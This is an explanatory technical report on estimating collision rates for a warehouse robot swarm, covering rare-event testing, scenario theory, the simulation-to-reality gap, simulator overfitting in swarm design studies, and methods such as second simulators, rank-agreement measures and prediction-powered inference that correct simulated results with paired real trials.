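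Suppose five robots crowd into one aisle in 1 run out of 1,000, and 1 in 100 of these crowded runs ends in a harmful collision. If collisions never happen otherwise, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and designers would need a million ordinary runs to see about ten collisions. Instead, they can set up the simulator so that half of all runs are crowded. They could then expect 1,000 crowded runs and ten collisions in 2,000 runs. Because crowding is 500 times as frequent in the simulator as in use, each collision counts as 1/500 of a failure. Ten collisions therefore count as 0.02 failures in 2,000 runs, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

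The designers can run fewer tests only if they know two things. They must know how often crowding occurs in the real warehouse, because if the true figure is 1 in 100, their estimate of the collision rate is ten times too low. They must also know that collisions happen only with crowding. If 1 in 10,000 uncrowded runs also ended in a collision, the total rate would be about eleven times the estimate, but the 1,000 uncrowded test runs would have only a 10 per cent chance of including such a collision. The test results alone cannot support an upper limit below 3 in 1,000 for the collision rate in uncrowded runs.

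Another technique, splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If one run in 1,000 brings two robots within a metre of each other, one in 1,000 of these brings them within 20 cm, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a collision, the overall collision rate is 10⁻⁹ per run. Designers can estimate the probability of each step from thousands of runs by restarting the simulation from saved near misses. This assumes that every collision passes through these steps and that the saved near misses represent all the ways of reaching each step.

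A program can also search for failures, without estimating how often they occur, by repeatedly changing the starting conditions to bring the robots closer together. This is a good way to find faults to repair. But a search that finds nothing does not bound the failure rate, because its runs are not a random sample of the runs that occur in use.

### Probabilistic guarantees for self-adaptive software

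*Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) compares three statistical methods on software that adapts while it runs. One example is a simulated tele-assistance service for patients with chronic diseases. It sends requests to outside providers, for instance to change a dose or call an ambulance, and learns to favour providers that respond reliably. In each test, Mandrioli and Maggio randomly varied the number and type of requests and the availability and reliability of the providers. They then measured the average number of attempts the service needed per request, where one is ideal.

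The Monte Carlo method, as they apply it, takes the mean of many random tests. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst results and uses it to estimate the probability of even worse ones. Scenario theory takes the worst result so far as a limit and calculates how likely a future test is to exceed it. If ε is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding the limit, and β the probability that n tests would have missed a true risk of that size, then

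(1 − ε)ⁿ = β

With β = 0.05 this is the zero-failure bound, except that engineers can set the limit after seeing the results.

| Method | Result for the tele-assistance service | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | About 1.45 attempts on average | Enough tests for the mean to settle, and a finite variance |
| Extreme value theory | A chance of 0.37 to 0.92 per cent of more than 1.9 attempts | Enough extreme results to show the shape of the tail |
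| Scenario theory | At most 2.081 attempts in 98 per cent of cases, with 99.996 per cent confidence | Independent random tests that match the conditions of use |

The mean settled after only about 25 tests, but researchers can learn little from it about rare failures. The estimate from extreme value theory varied with the number of worst results they included. With the worst 100, the estimated chance of more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92 per cent, but with the worst 25 it was 0.37 per cent. The researchers could not tell from the theory which figure was more reliable.

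Scenario theory lets engineers calculate exactly how much confidence further tests would add. The worst result was the same after 250 tests as after 500, but confidence in the 98 per cent figure rose from 99.36 to 99.996 per cent. Mandrioli and Maggio prefer the theory for this reason and because it requires no assumption about how the results are distributed. Their criticism of Monte Carlo methods applies to averages, though, and testers who count failures in random runs can also calculate exact confidence limits.

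The guarantee from scenario theory is also modest by safety standards. Even at the usual 95 per cent confidence, 500 tests leave up to a 0.6 per cent chance of a result worse than 2.081 attempts, with no limit on how much worse. The worst result so far rose from 1.85 to 2.08 attempts at test 226, after more than a hundred tests without a new maximum.

Engineers also have to choose which inputs to vary. If they fix something that changes in use, such as the proportion of urgent items in the warehouse, the guarantee does not cover those changes. If they vary something that will stay fixed, the limit may be needlessly pessimistic. When the tests come from a running adaptive system, what it learned in one test may affect the next. Mandrioli and Maggio suggest a delay between tests to make them independent, but this works only if the effect of earlier experience fades.

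### Failure rates within reach

Trials on real machines can bound the rate of failures that happen fairly often. If ten warehouse testbeds ran around the clock for a year without a harmful collision, the result would support a limit of about 3 such collisions per 100,000 hours of operation. They would need more than 340 years without one to support a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, where ultra-high reliability begins. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

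Simulation can extend the range of failure rates that tests can check by several orders of magnitude, and rare-event methods can extend it further, but only as far as engineers can justify the simulator and their account of how failures arise. An upper limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a real swarm would depend almost entirely on that justification.

Whether a limit is good enough depends on how many systems will run and how bad the failure is. At 1 harmful collision in 10,000 runs, one warehouse working eight hours a day would have a collision about every six months, while 1,000 such warehouses would have almost six a day. Designers who need a much lower rate can sometimes change the system so that the claim no longer depends on counting runs. If no robot can exceed 0.25 m/s, for example, two robots cannot collide at more than 0.5 m/s. But the robots would then work at an eighth of their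 top speed, and engineers would still have to show that the speed limiter is reliable.

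## Whether behaviour in the simulator carries over to the real world

Simulator runs without failures are better evidence about the real swarm when |r_0 − r_sim| is small, where r_sim is the failure rate in the simulator and r_0 is the rate in the warehouse on the day of release. Roboticists have mostly studied the gap between simulation and reality as a loss of performance, such as fewer items delivered, and have seldom measured harmful failures. Their experiments still show when simulated behaviour carries over to real robots and what tends to go wrong when it doesn't.

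### Nine ways to evolve a swarm

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021) compared nine versions of neuro-evolution, in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the neural network that steers each robot. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues knew of no published study that had compared such methods on several missions and reported results from real robots. They used 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 cm wide, in a walled arena of 4.91 m². Each network set the speeds of its robot's two wheels using 24 values from sensors that detect obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and neighbouring robots.

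The five missions lasted two or three minutes each. The robots had to gather on either of two black areas, gather on one particular black area, travel back and forth between food sources and a nest, assemble in a shelter with walls on three sides, or pass through a gate in one direction only.

The simplest method, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and adds 80 mutated copies of them. The other methods used three more advanced algorithms, one of which, NEAT, also alters the structure of the network. Each method produced ten designs for every mission, with a limit of 200,000 simulated runs per design. The simulator's robot models came from measurements of real e-pucks. All the methods added noise to the simulation and varied the starting conditions, which is standard practice for reducing the reality gap. The researchers then loaded the software onto the robots unchanged.

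The two baselines were Chocolate, a modular design method, and a random walk. Chocolate builds a robot's program from six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as being on a black floor. In the random walk, each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The random walk involves no optimisation, so a design method that cannot outperform it has failed.

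In simulation, all nine methods clearly beat the random walk and performed about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they were at best marginally better than the random walk, and all nine were significantly worse than Chocolate. The differences between the nine in simulation also disappeared, so a designer would have gained nothing by using the simulator to pick the best one. Chocolate's performance dropped too, but much less, and its robots still carried out the missions satisfactorily.

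### Why the random walk matters

The random walk scored about the same in simulation and in reality, and the robots' paths looked almost identical. If the simulator had badly misrepresented the robots' wheels or obstacle sensors, the random walk's results should have differed too. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably faithful and that the evolved designs performed worse in reality because the search had fitted them to the simulator's peculiarities.

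The random walk tests only part of the simulator. Robots that wander at random ignore light, floor colour and neighbours, and they seldom form a dense crowd. Their score also starts low, so it has less room to fall. Chocolate provides better evidence because its robots used all these sensors and gathered in groups, and its designs came from the same simulator with the same number of runs.

### Overfitting to the simulator

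In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data and then does badly on new data. A search for robot designs can overfit a simulator in the same way. For example, if simulated robots slide along walls more easily than real ones, the search will favour designs that steer by sliding along walls.

A small calculation with invented figures shows that this can happen even if the simulator is right on average. A search tries 10,000 designs, whose real scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. For each design the simulator adds an error, which is zero on average but differs between designs. If the errors are independent of the real scores and both follow a normal distribution, the design with the best simulated score will be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. Only part of that lead is real, namely the fraction

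σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_e²)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the real scores and σ_e that of the errors. The table compares a flexible design method, which can exploit many quirks of the simulator and so has large errors, with a restricted method.

| Method | σ_e | Best simulated score | Real score of that design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 10 | 154 | 127 |
| Restricted | 5 | 143 | 134 |

The flexible method outperforms the competition in simulation but does worse than it in reality (a rank inversion). A design that nobody chose for its simulated score, such as the random walk, has an expected error of zero, so on average its performance does not drop in the real world.

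Chocolate is based on the trade-off between bias and variance. In statistics, a model's expected squared error is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and a remainder that no model can remove. Bias is error from being unable to represent the right answer, and variance is error from sensitivity to the particular training data. A flexible model has low bias and high variance. A neural network can produce almost any response to its sensors, including responses that work only in the simulator. With 12 modules, Chocolate can express far fewer behaviours, so it may miss the best one, but it can also produce fewer that work only in the simulator. The calculation above leaves out the risk of missing the best behaviour, because it assumes that both methods have equally good designs to choose from.

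The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others. Chocolate differs from the networks not only in flexibility but also in having modules written by people, and a hand-written rule for moving towards light may be robust for other reasons. The size of the networks also made no clear difference. The simplest have 50 adjustable connections and the largest fixed ones about 350, yet all nine methods performed similarly on the real robots. If flexibility alone determined the loss, the larger networks should have done worse, unless 50 connections are already enough to overfit.

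### A loss between two simulators

A common explanation for the loss is that reality is more complex than any simulation. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018), Ligot and Birattari tested this explanation without robots. They designed control software in one simulation model and evaluated it in a second model, a pseudo-reality. They found both a drop in performance and rank inversions.

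In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari used two simulation models, A and B, and two missions, foraging and gathering on one of two areas. They chose model B by trial and error to reproduce what earlier researchers had seen with physical robots. The foraging designs that EvoStick produced in model A did significantly worse in model B (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷). Performance dropped even though the researchers could rule out that model B, which stood in for reality, was more complex than model A.

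One objection is that they picked the second model because it produced a loss. They therefore ran a second experiment, drawing many pseudo-realities at random from the neighbourhood of the design model, and the loss appeared again.

These results support the overfitting explanation, because a design that exploits the quirks of one model can fail in any model that lacks them. Making a simulator more detailed therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a detailed simulator has quirks too. The results also suggest an easy test for the warehouse: the designers could run their finished rules in a second simulator before trusting the first. The results don't establish how well such a test predicts real performance, and Ligot (2023) wrote in his doctoral thesis that the field lacked a reliable procedure for predicting it.

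### Friction, crowds and unequal robots

Hasselmann and colleagues also compared the paths of the simulated and real robots. The real e-pucks clustered more than the simulated ones, mostly against the walls. The researchers think the simulator underestimated friction, so simulated robots slipped past walls and each other where real ones got stuck. The simulated robots also moved in orderly circles, whereas some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths, probably because sensors and motors vary slightly between real robots but were identical in the simulation. The researchers inferred both causes from the paths and did not measure them separately.

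Both differences grew as more robots converged on the same place. Friction between robots matters only when they touch, and they touch more often in a crowd. A robot that strays from its path changes what its neighbours detect, so they change course too, and a robot in a crowd has more neighbours. A mission that requires robots to gather therefore puts them in the conditions the simulator reproduces least well.

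The warehouse has the same problem around its delivery area. Twenty e-pucks cover less than 2 per cent of their arena, and 20 DOTS robots, which are larger, cover about 1 per cent of a 10 m by 10 m floor. But if DOTS robots crowd around the delivery area at four per square metre, the limit in the cloakroom swarm's operating conditions, they cover about 20 per cent of the floor there. A simulator that accurately predicts traffic between the shelves may still be wrong about the queue at the delivery area.

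*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a review by university and NVIDIA researchers, lists many other causes. Motors respond with a delay, sensor errors depend on temperature and lighting, and parts wear out. Most simulators also leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age, so a warehouse robot near the end of its shift may have weaker motors than its simulated copy. Communication in simulators is nearly perfect, the same error Phillips and colleagues discovered when their drones lost four messages in ten.

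### More accurate and more varied simulators

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap itself from the performance gap, which is

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where π is the control software and J its expected score. If the score is the share of runs with a harmful collision, G is the term |r_0 − r_sim|. The distinction matters because a design can have a small performance gap in an inaccurate simulator if it does not depend on whatever the simulator gets wrong. The review accordingly treats a perfect simulator as both unattainable and unnecessary.

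Some remedies make the simulator more accurate. Engineers can measure a robot's mass, friction and delays and enter them into the simulator. They can also train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements, then use it to correct the simulator's output. The review cites one such network that added aerodynamic forces missing from a simulation of fast drones.

Hasselmann and colleagues warn that corrections made after watching particular designs fail may help only with those designs, and not with other missions or robots. What to model accurately also depends on the purpose. Aljalbout and colleagues report that learned models that were most accurate in situations where the robot scores well led to better control than models with uniform accuracy. For safety, a simulator needs to be accurate when robots nearly collide, and a designer who improves it only with deliveries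 in mind may neglect those situations.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator widely instead of making it more accurate. Each training run uses new random values for properties such as friction, mass, delay and lighting, so a design scores well only if it works across the whole range of values. The designers hope that the real values fall within that range. Some versions start with a narrow range and widen it as the robot improves.

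According to Aljalbout and colleagues, this method contributed to some of the greatest successes of recent years. Four-legged robots that learned to walk in simulation have crossed difficult terrain, a robot hand has learned to manipulate objects, and drones have beaten human champions in races. Simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors also helped, because they make it practical to train under many conditions.

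Differences in training and task could explain why the nine methods for e-pucks failed despite these successes elsewhere. The e-puck methods also used noise and varied starting conditions, but noise around a fixed value of friction is a weaker remedy than a wide range of friction values, so the experiment did not fully test domain randomisation. A walking robot or a racing drone deals mainly with the ground or the air, whereas a swarm robot also has to deal with 19 others, whose small deviations affect its own path. The last step the review describes is a trial in the real environment, after which engineers adjust the simulator and train again, so much of the recent success rests partly on real trials.

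### Restricting what the search can choose

Chocolate counters overfitting directly by using a small set of modules. It has the strongest evidence among the swarm studies because the researchers compared it with alternatives on the same robots. Its results also held on a second type of robot. However, designers must write suitable modules in advance, and Chocolate cannot solve a mission that needs a behaviour outside its set.

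Hasselmann and colleagues suggest applying the idea to neural networks through regularisation techniques, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. One such technique, early stopping, ends the search before the designs have adapted to the simulator's details. Earlier results were promising, but nobody has turned it into a reliable method for swarms. Another approach restricts the search to designs whose real performance the simulator probably predicts correctly. Identifying those designs requires trials with real robots during the search.

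### Simulators that are worse than reality

Engineers usually test a bridge model with a heavier load than they expect in use. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, apply a similar idea to swarms by making the simulated robots less capable than the real ones. If a behaviour emerges even then, it should also emerge in reality. In symbols, they aim for

B_r(E) ≥ B_s(E)

where B_s(E) is the probability that the behaviour emerges in the simulator under conditions E, and B_r(E) is the corresponding probability for real robots.

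The researchers tried this with milling, in which robots circle around a common centre. Each robot turns one way if its single forward sensor detects another robot and the other way if not. They measured the speeds, turning rates and sensor range of their Flockbots, which are 15 cm wide. They then gave the simulated robots a smaller field of detection and more variation between individuals than the real ones had. They used this simulator to map which combinations of speed and turning rate led to milling, collisions or the robots drifting apart.

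Nine real robots milled on the first attempt at the recommended settings of 0.15 m/s and 0.75 radians per second. In nine experiments with various settings, the real robots behaved as the map predicted five times and milled more readily than predicted the other four. When small airships and a cheaper wheeled robot could not mill in the pessimistic simulator, the researchers changed robots instead of spending months on adjustments.

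In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) used the approach to look for any collective behaviour that eight small robots could produce. They measured the robots, set the simulator's friction by staging collisions, and limited the speed to 9 cm/s because the sensors missed other robots at higher speeds. They also improved the robots, for instance by adding a shield that stopped the wheels from jamming in a collision. For comparison, they ran the search in a simulator with almost none of these measurements.

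| Simulator | Behaviours tried on real robots | Worked at the first attempt | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With measurements | 30 | 20 (67 per cent) | 27 (90 per cent) |
| Without | 18 | 4 (22 per cent) | 5 (28 per cent) |

The simulator without measurements also produced two behaviours that never worked on the real robots: sliding along the walls and slipping past each other after head-on collisions. Both depended on contact without friction, and neither turned up when the researchers searched with realistic friction. This is unusually direct evidence of a search exploiting a particular error in a simulator. The researchers introduced friction, slower driving and the shield together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. They also counted a behaviour as successful if the swarm as a whole showed it, without checking whether individual robots followed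 their simulated paths.

Pessimistic assumptions are also harder to choose for a swarm, because making individual robots worse does not always make the group worse. Vega and colleagues themselves mention bumblebees, which keep their nest at a stable temperature because individual bees start to fan or warm it at different temperatures. Two identical warehouse robots that meet in an aisle might give way to each other for ever, whereas one of two slightly different robots would soon go first. A designer who exaggerates the differences between the simulated robots would then underestimate the number of jams. It is obvious which assumptions are pessimistic for a single robot's braking distance, but designers have to find out by experiment which are pessimistic for a swarm.

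### Moving to a different robot

Warehouses sometimes replace their machines, which raises a similar problem. Kegeleirs and Garzón Ramos compared three e-pucks with three Mercators, robots about three times as large. The researchers used Chocolate and EvoStick to produce 120 designs for three missions, then ran each design once in simulation and once on physical robots.

EvoStick beat Chocolate in simulation when each design ran on the robot it was made for. When the researchers moved the finished designs to the other robot, Chocolate did better. This reversal resembles the one between simulation and reality, and Kegeleirs and Garzón Ramos attribute both to EvoStick overfitting the simulated model of one robot. To their surprise, EvoStick's designs did better in the physical trials on the Mercators than on the e-pucks, the robots EvoStick was developed for. The performance lost between simulation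 and reality therefore depends on the robot as well as the design method, so a method's results on one robot may not predict its results on another.

The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot instead of copying the finished software. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2024 journal article, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. But the new design is a different program, so the old program's test results can't support a safety claim about it. The experiments also used only three robots in each swarm, so they involved little of the crowding that caused trouble among the 20 e-pucks.

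### High scores and safe behaviour

All these studies measured whether a swarm did its job, not whether it did so safely. The e-puck scores counted robots in the right place or completed trips, and did not directly deduct points when robots bumped into each other. A swarm might deliver as many items as its simulation predicted and still have twice as many harmful collisions as predicted. A swarm can also deliver little without causing harmful collisions, since robots stuck against a wall cannot hit anything at speed.

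There are also far too few real trials to support claims about rare failures. If each of one method's ten designs for a mission had completed one real run without a harmful collision, the zero-failure bound would show only that such collisions occur in fewer than 26 per cent of such runs. So even when a method's scores carry over well, these trials do not show that its failure rate does too.

Penalising collisions in the score would not solve the problem, because the search would also favour designs whose collisions the simulator fails to register. The design model would then tend to underestimate the winning design's failure rate for the same reason that it tends to overestimate its delivery score. Designers should therefore estimate the failure rate in a model that the search never used, and preferably also on real robots.

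### Conditions under which behaviour has carried over

The table compares the conditions under which researchers have observed good transfer at release with conditions in the warehouse. The results all concern performance, and none guarantees that the next design will transfer.

| Condition | Observed result | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The search can combine only a few ready-made behaviours | Chocolate's designs worked on 20 e-pucks in all five of Hasselmann and colleagues' missions | Possible if hand-written rules are good enough for the job |
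| The simulator reflects measured friction and sensing, and the robots drive slowly enough for their sensors | 27 of Mattson and colleagues' 30 behaviours worked within three attempts | Requires measurements on the actual floor, and slower deliveries |
| The simulated robots are less capable than the real ones | Vega and colleagues' nine robots milled at the first attempt | Straightforward for braking, uncertain for jams |
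| Training covers a wide range of physical conditions, and engineers adjust the simulator after real trials | Walking robots and racing drones in Aljalbout and colleagues' review | Promising for a single robot's driving, with little evidence for crowds |
| Designers run the method again for each new type of robot | Better performance than with copied software in both of Kegeleirs's studies | Requires new tests whenever the owner changes the machines |

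## How to check that simulated results predict real ones

Measuring friction, restricting designs and using pessimistic simulators have all helped robots behave in reality as they did in simulation, but the designers of the warehouse swarm cannot tell from this whether their own results will carry over. To check, they can run the finished rules in another simulator, compare simulated and real scores for several designs, or repeat some real trials in the simulator and use the differences to correct the simulated result.

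### Testing a design in a second simulator

The cheapest check, which needs no robots, is to run the finished software in a second simulation model, called a pseudo-reality. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) examined whether this predicts real performance better than the usual practice of running the software again in the model used to design it. They gathered 1,021 software designs from seven earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 missions. All the designs had been produced using the same simulation model and run on real e-puck robots, most of them only once.

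For each design, they compared the real score with predictions from three sources: the design model, a pseudo-reality they had picked by hand in earlier work, and a model drawn at random from a range of possible models. They measured the error as ((predicted score − real score) / real score)². They also formed 43,520 pairs of designs and counted how often the design with the higher predicted score was better in reality. The last column shows how far, on average, the real score of the design chosen by predicted score fell below that of the better design in the pair.

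| Model used for the prediction | Median squared relative error | Better design picked | Average loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | 1.0 | 47 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Hand-picked pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 54 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Randomly drawn pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 51 per cent | 24 per cent |

An error of 1.0 means the prediction was wrong by as much as the real score, for example a prediction of 20 deliveries when the robots made 10. With the hand-picked model, the typical prediction was wrong by about half the real score.

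Designers who compared two designs in the design model did no better than chance, which would pick the better design half the time. A pseudo-reality helped only slightly, although it predicted the scores much more accurately. This can happen because a model can correct inflated scores without ranking the designs correctly.

The results depended heavily on how the design was produced. For neural networks produced by evolutionary search, predictions from the design model had a median error of almost 26, so the typical prediction was wrong by about five times the real score. The hand-picked pseudo-reality reduced this error to 1. For designs built from ready-made modules or written by people, all three predictions had median errors of 0.1 or less, and a second simulator did little to improve accuracy.

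When the two designs came from different families, the hand-picked pseudo-reality identified the better one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the design model. Within a family, each of the three predictions was right only 45 or 46 per cent of the time. Ligot and Birattari explain that designs from the same family are hard to rank because they perform similarly in reality. The warehouse designers can therefore use a second simulator to find out whether an evolved controller is likely to disappoint, but they can't use it to choose among ten of them.

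Using more pseudo-realities helps up to a point. Taking the median prediction of 50 random models instead of one reduced the error from 0.41 to about 0.30, but the researchers still picked the better design only 53 per cent of the time. Using 500 models gave no further improvement.

The hand-picked model had predicted well because no search had fitted designs to its quirks, not because it was more realistic. The researchers tested this by running the design methods Chocolate and EvoStick in that model and trying the results on 20 real e-pucks. The new designs did no better in reality than those from the usual design model. EvoStick's designs scored 86 per cent lower on the robots than in the hand-picked model, about the same drop as before. If the warehouse designers start adjusting their rules to score well in the second simulator, they will need a third one to check them.

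### Measures of agreement

Designers who have run several designs on real robots can measure how well the simulated and real scores agree. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they show no linear relation.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It penalises a simulator that ranks every design correctly if the relationship between simulated and real scores is a curve instead of a straight line. When all the designs perform similarly, it can also change drastically because of small differences in their real scores. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, which avoids the first problem, but it treats a swap between two nearly equal designs like a swap between a good design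 and a useless one.

They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts designs i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores, and otherwise it is zero. Each design's largest violation goes into the average:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0]

where N is the number of designs and Rᵢ the real score of design i. Suppose three versions of the warehouse rules complete 80, 75 and 40 per cent of real runs without a jam. A simulator that swaps only the best two has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. One that reverses the whole order has an MMRV of (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.40)/3, or about 0.38.

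None of these measures detects an error that affects all designs equally. If a simulator showed exactly half the real collision rate for every design, its correlation would be 1 and its MMRV 0. Designers could safely use it to choose between designs, but its collision rates would all be half the true ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild case of this. The simulator ranked control programs much as real tests did, but on three of four tasks it tended to give slightly higher scores than the real robots achieved.

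### Agreement in recent robot simulators

Most recent studies of how well simulated results match real ones concern robot arms that handle objects. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, built simulated copies of a plush toy, a rope and a T-shaped block from videos of the real objects. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, generated a whole simulated scene from a single video. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators, REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, on the same five control programs.

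| Simulator | Tested by | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimFoundry | Its developers, on 7 tasks | 0.91 on average | 0.018 |
| Zhang and colleagues' simulator | Its developers, on 3 tasks | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| REALM | The comparison of three simulators | 0.79 on average | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | The same comparison | 0.73 on average | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | The same comparison | 0.40 on average | 0.128 |

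The highest figures come from teams testing their own simulators. Li and colleagues, who built SIMPLER, had reported a strong correlation in about 1,500 trials with earlier control programs. Ranawaka and colleagues tested a rival simulator, PolaRiS, alongside their own and measured a correlation more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS. PolaRiS does better when engineers first train the control programs briefly on its simulated data, a step the comparison did not include. Such training complicates a safety claim because engineers are then testing a modified program.

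The numbers of programs and trials are also small. A correlation of 0.79 from five programs has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, by the usual approximation. In the comparison of three simulators, each program had only five real runs for each combination of task and type of change, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Agreement also varied with the type of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five programs matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or blurred the images.

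Simulation predicted real results better for these arms than for the e-puck swarms, perhaps partly because the control programs were trained differently. Zhang and colleagues trained their programs only on real data, as did Li and colleagues, so the programs had not been fitted to the simulator's errors. Every automatic method in Ligot and Birattari's collection, by contrast, had optimised its designs in simulation. The results for single arms also do not show that a simulator can predict what happens when 20 robots crowd together.

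It also matters for safety whether simulated robots fail for the same reasons as real ones. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, unfamiliar objects harmed the real robots' performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes did far more damage than unfamiliar objects. Engineers who relied on VLA-Arena would therefore have focused on layout changes when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem for the real robots.

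Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what a robot's actions would lead to. Their errors can be harder to notice because the video looks plausible. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model of this type whose videos often showed failed grasps as successes, most noticeably where success was rare. The videos were compared with a conventional simulator, not a real robot. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), researchers varied only the number of steps in which the model generates its prediction. With only two steps, some of the models ranked two control programs in the opposite order to reality. A check on a simulator therefore applies only to the settings used in that check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing the scores, rankings and types of failure from learned simulators with paired real outcomes, and recalibrating the simulators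 after any change.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Designers can also use an inaccurate simulator if they measure its error on a sample of real trials and correct for it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, does this by combining a few real measurements with many predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots, under the name SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

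In the warehouse, the designers would first draw n situations at random from the real operating conditions, each with its own orders, shelf layout and starting positions. They run each situation with the real swarm and recreate it in the simulator. For situation i, let Yᵢ be the real result and fᵢ the simulated one, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The designers then simulate N further situations drawn in the same way, with results f′ⱼ. Their estimate of the real success rate is

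μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f′ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average of the many simulated runs, and the second corrects it. If the true success rate is R in reality and F in the simulator, the first term has an expected value of F and the second has an expected value of R − F, so their sum has an expected value of R however inaccurate the simulator is.

Suppose a run succeeds if the swarm delivers all its orders without a jam. In 50 paired situations the real swarm succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the simulated one 82 per cent. In 5,000 further simulated runs the success rate is 80 per cent. The estimate is then

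0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68

This is slightly below the 0.70 from the real trials because the 50 paired situations happened to be a little easier than average, as the simulator's 82 per cent on them indicates.

The accuracy of the simulator affects how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and ρ the correlation between the two results for the same situation. The standard error is

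SE = √[σ_f²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f)/n]

For a yes-or-no result with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Here σ_Y² is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and σ_f², taken from the 5,000 runs, is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If ρ is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.048. The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 0.065, and the designers would need about 91 real trials to reach 0.048 without the simulation. More simulated runs wouldn't reduce the standard error much, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

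For this ρ, the simulator has to predict in which situations one particular swarm will succeed, whereas the correlations in the table of simulators compare average scores across tasks or programs. A simulator can rank designs well and still be poor at predicting when one swarm will succeed, especially if tiny differences at the start decide whether a jam forms.

### When the correction helps

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, since both the real and the simulated results of each pair vary. The simple estimator is more precise than real trials alone only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real results do. With very many simulated runs, this requires

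ρ > σ_f / 2σ_Y

which is 0.4 / (2 × 0.458), or about 0.44, in the example. Below that correlation, the designers would do better to ignore the simulator.

*PPI++* (2023) remedies this by multiplying both simulated terms by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the simple estimator, and a weight of 0 leaves only the real trials. With very many simulated runs, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_f, about 0.8 at a correlation of 0.7, and it makes the estimate at least as precise as one from real trials alone. The table shows both versions for the example.

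| Correlation | Standard error, simple estimator | Standard error, best weight | Real trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| 0.44 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.065 |

In practice, designers have to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, so they may not achieve quite these figures.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm. One control program had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate, and they tested it on about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For each object they averaged the results from five starting positions, giving partial credit for a grasp without a successful release. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated scores and 700 additional simulated objects, the confidence interval for the average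 score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method needed over 25 per cent fewer hardware trials to produce an interval of the same width. With a second control program, for which the correlation was 0.59, it needed over 20 per cent fewer.

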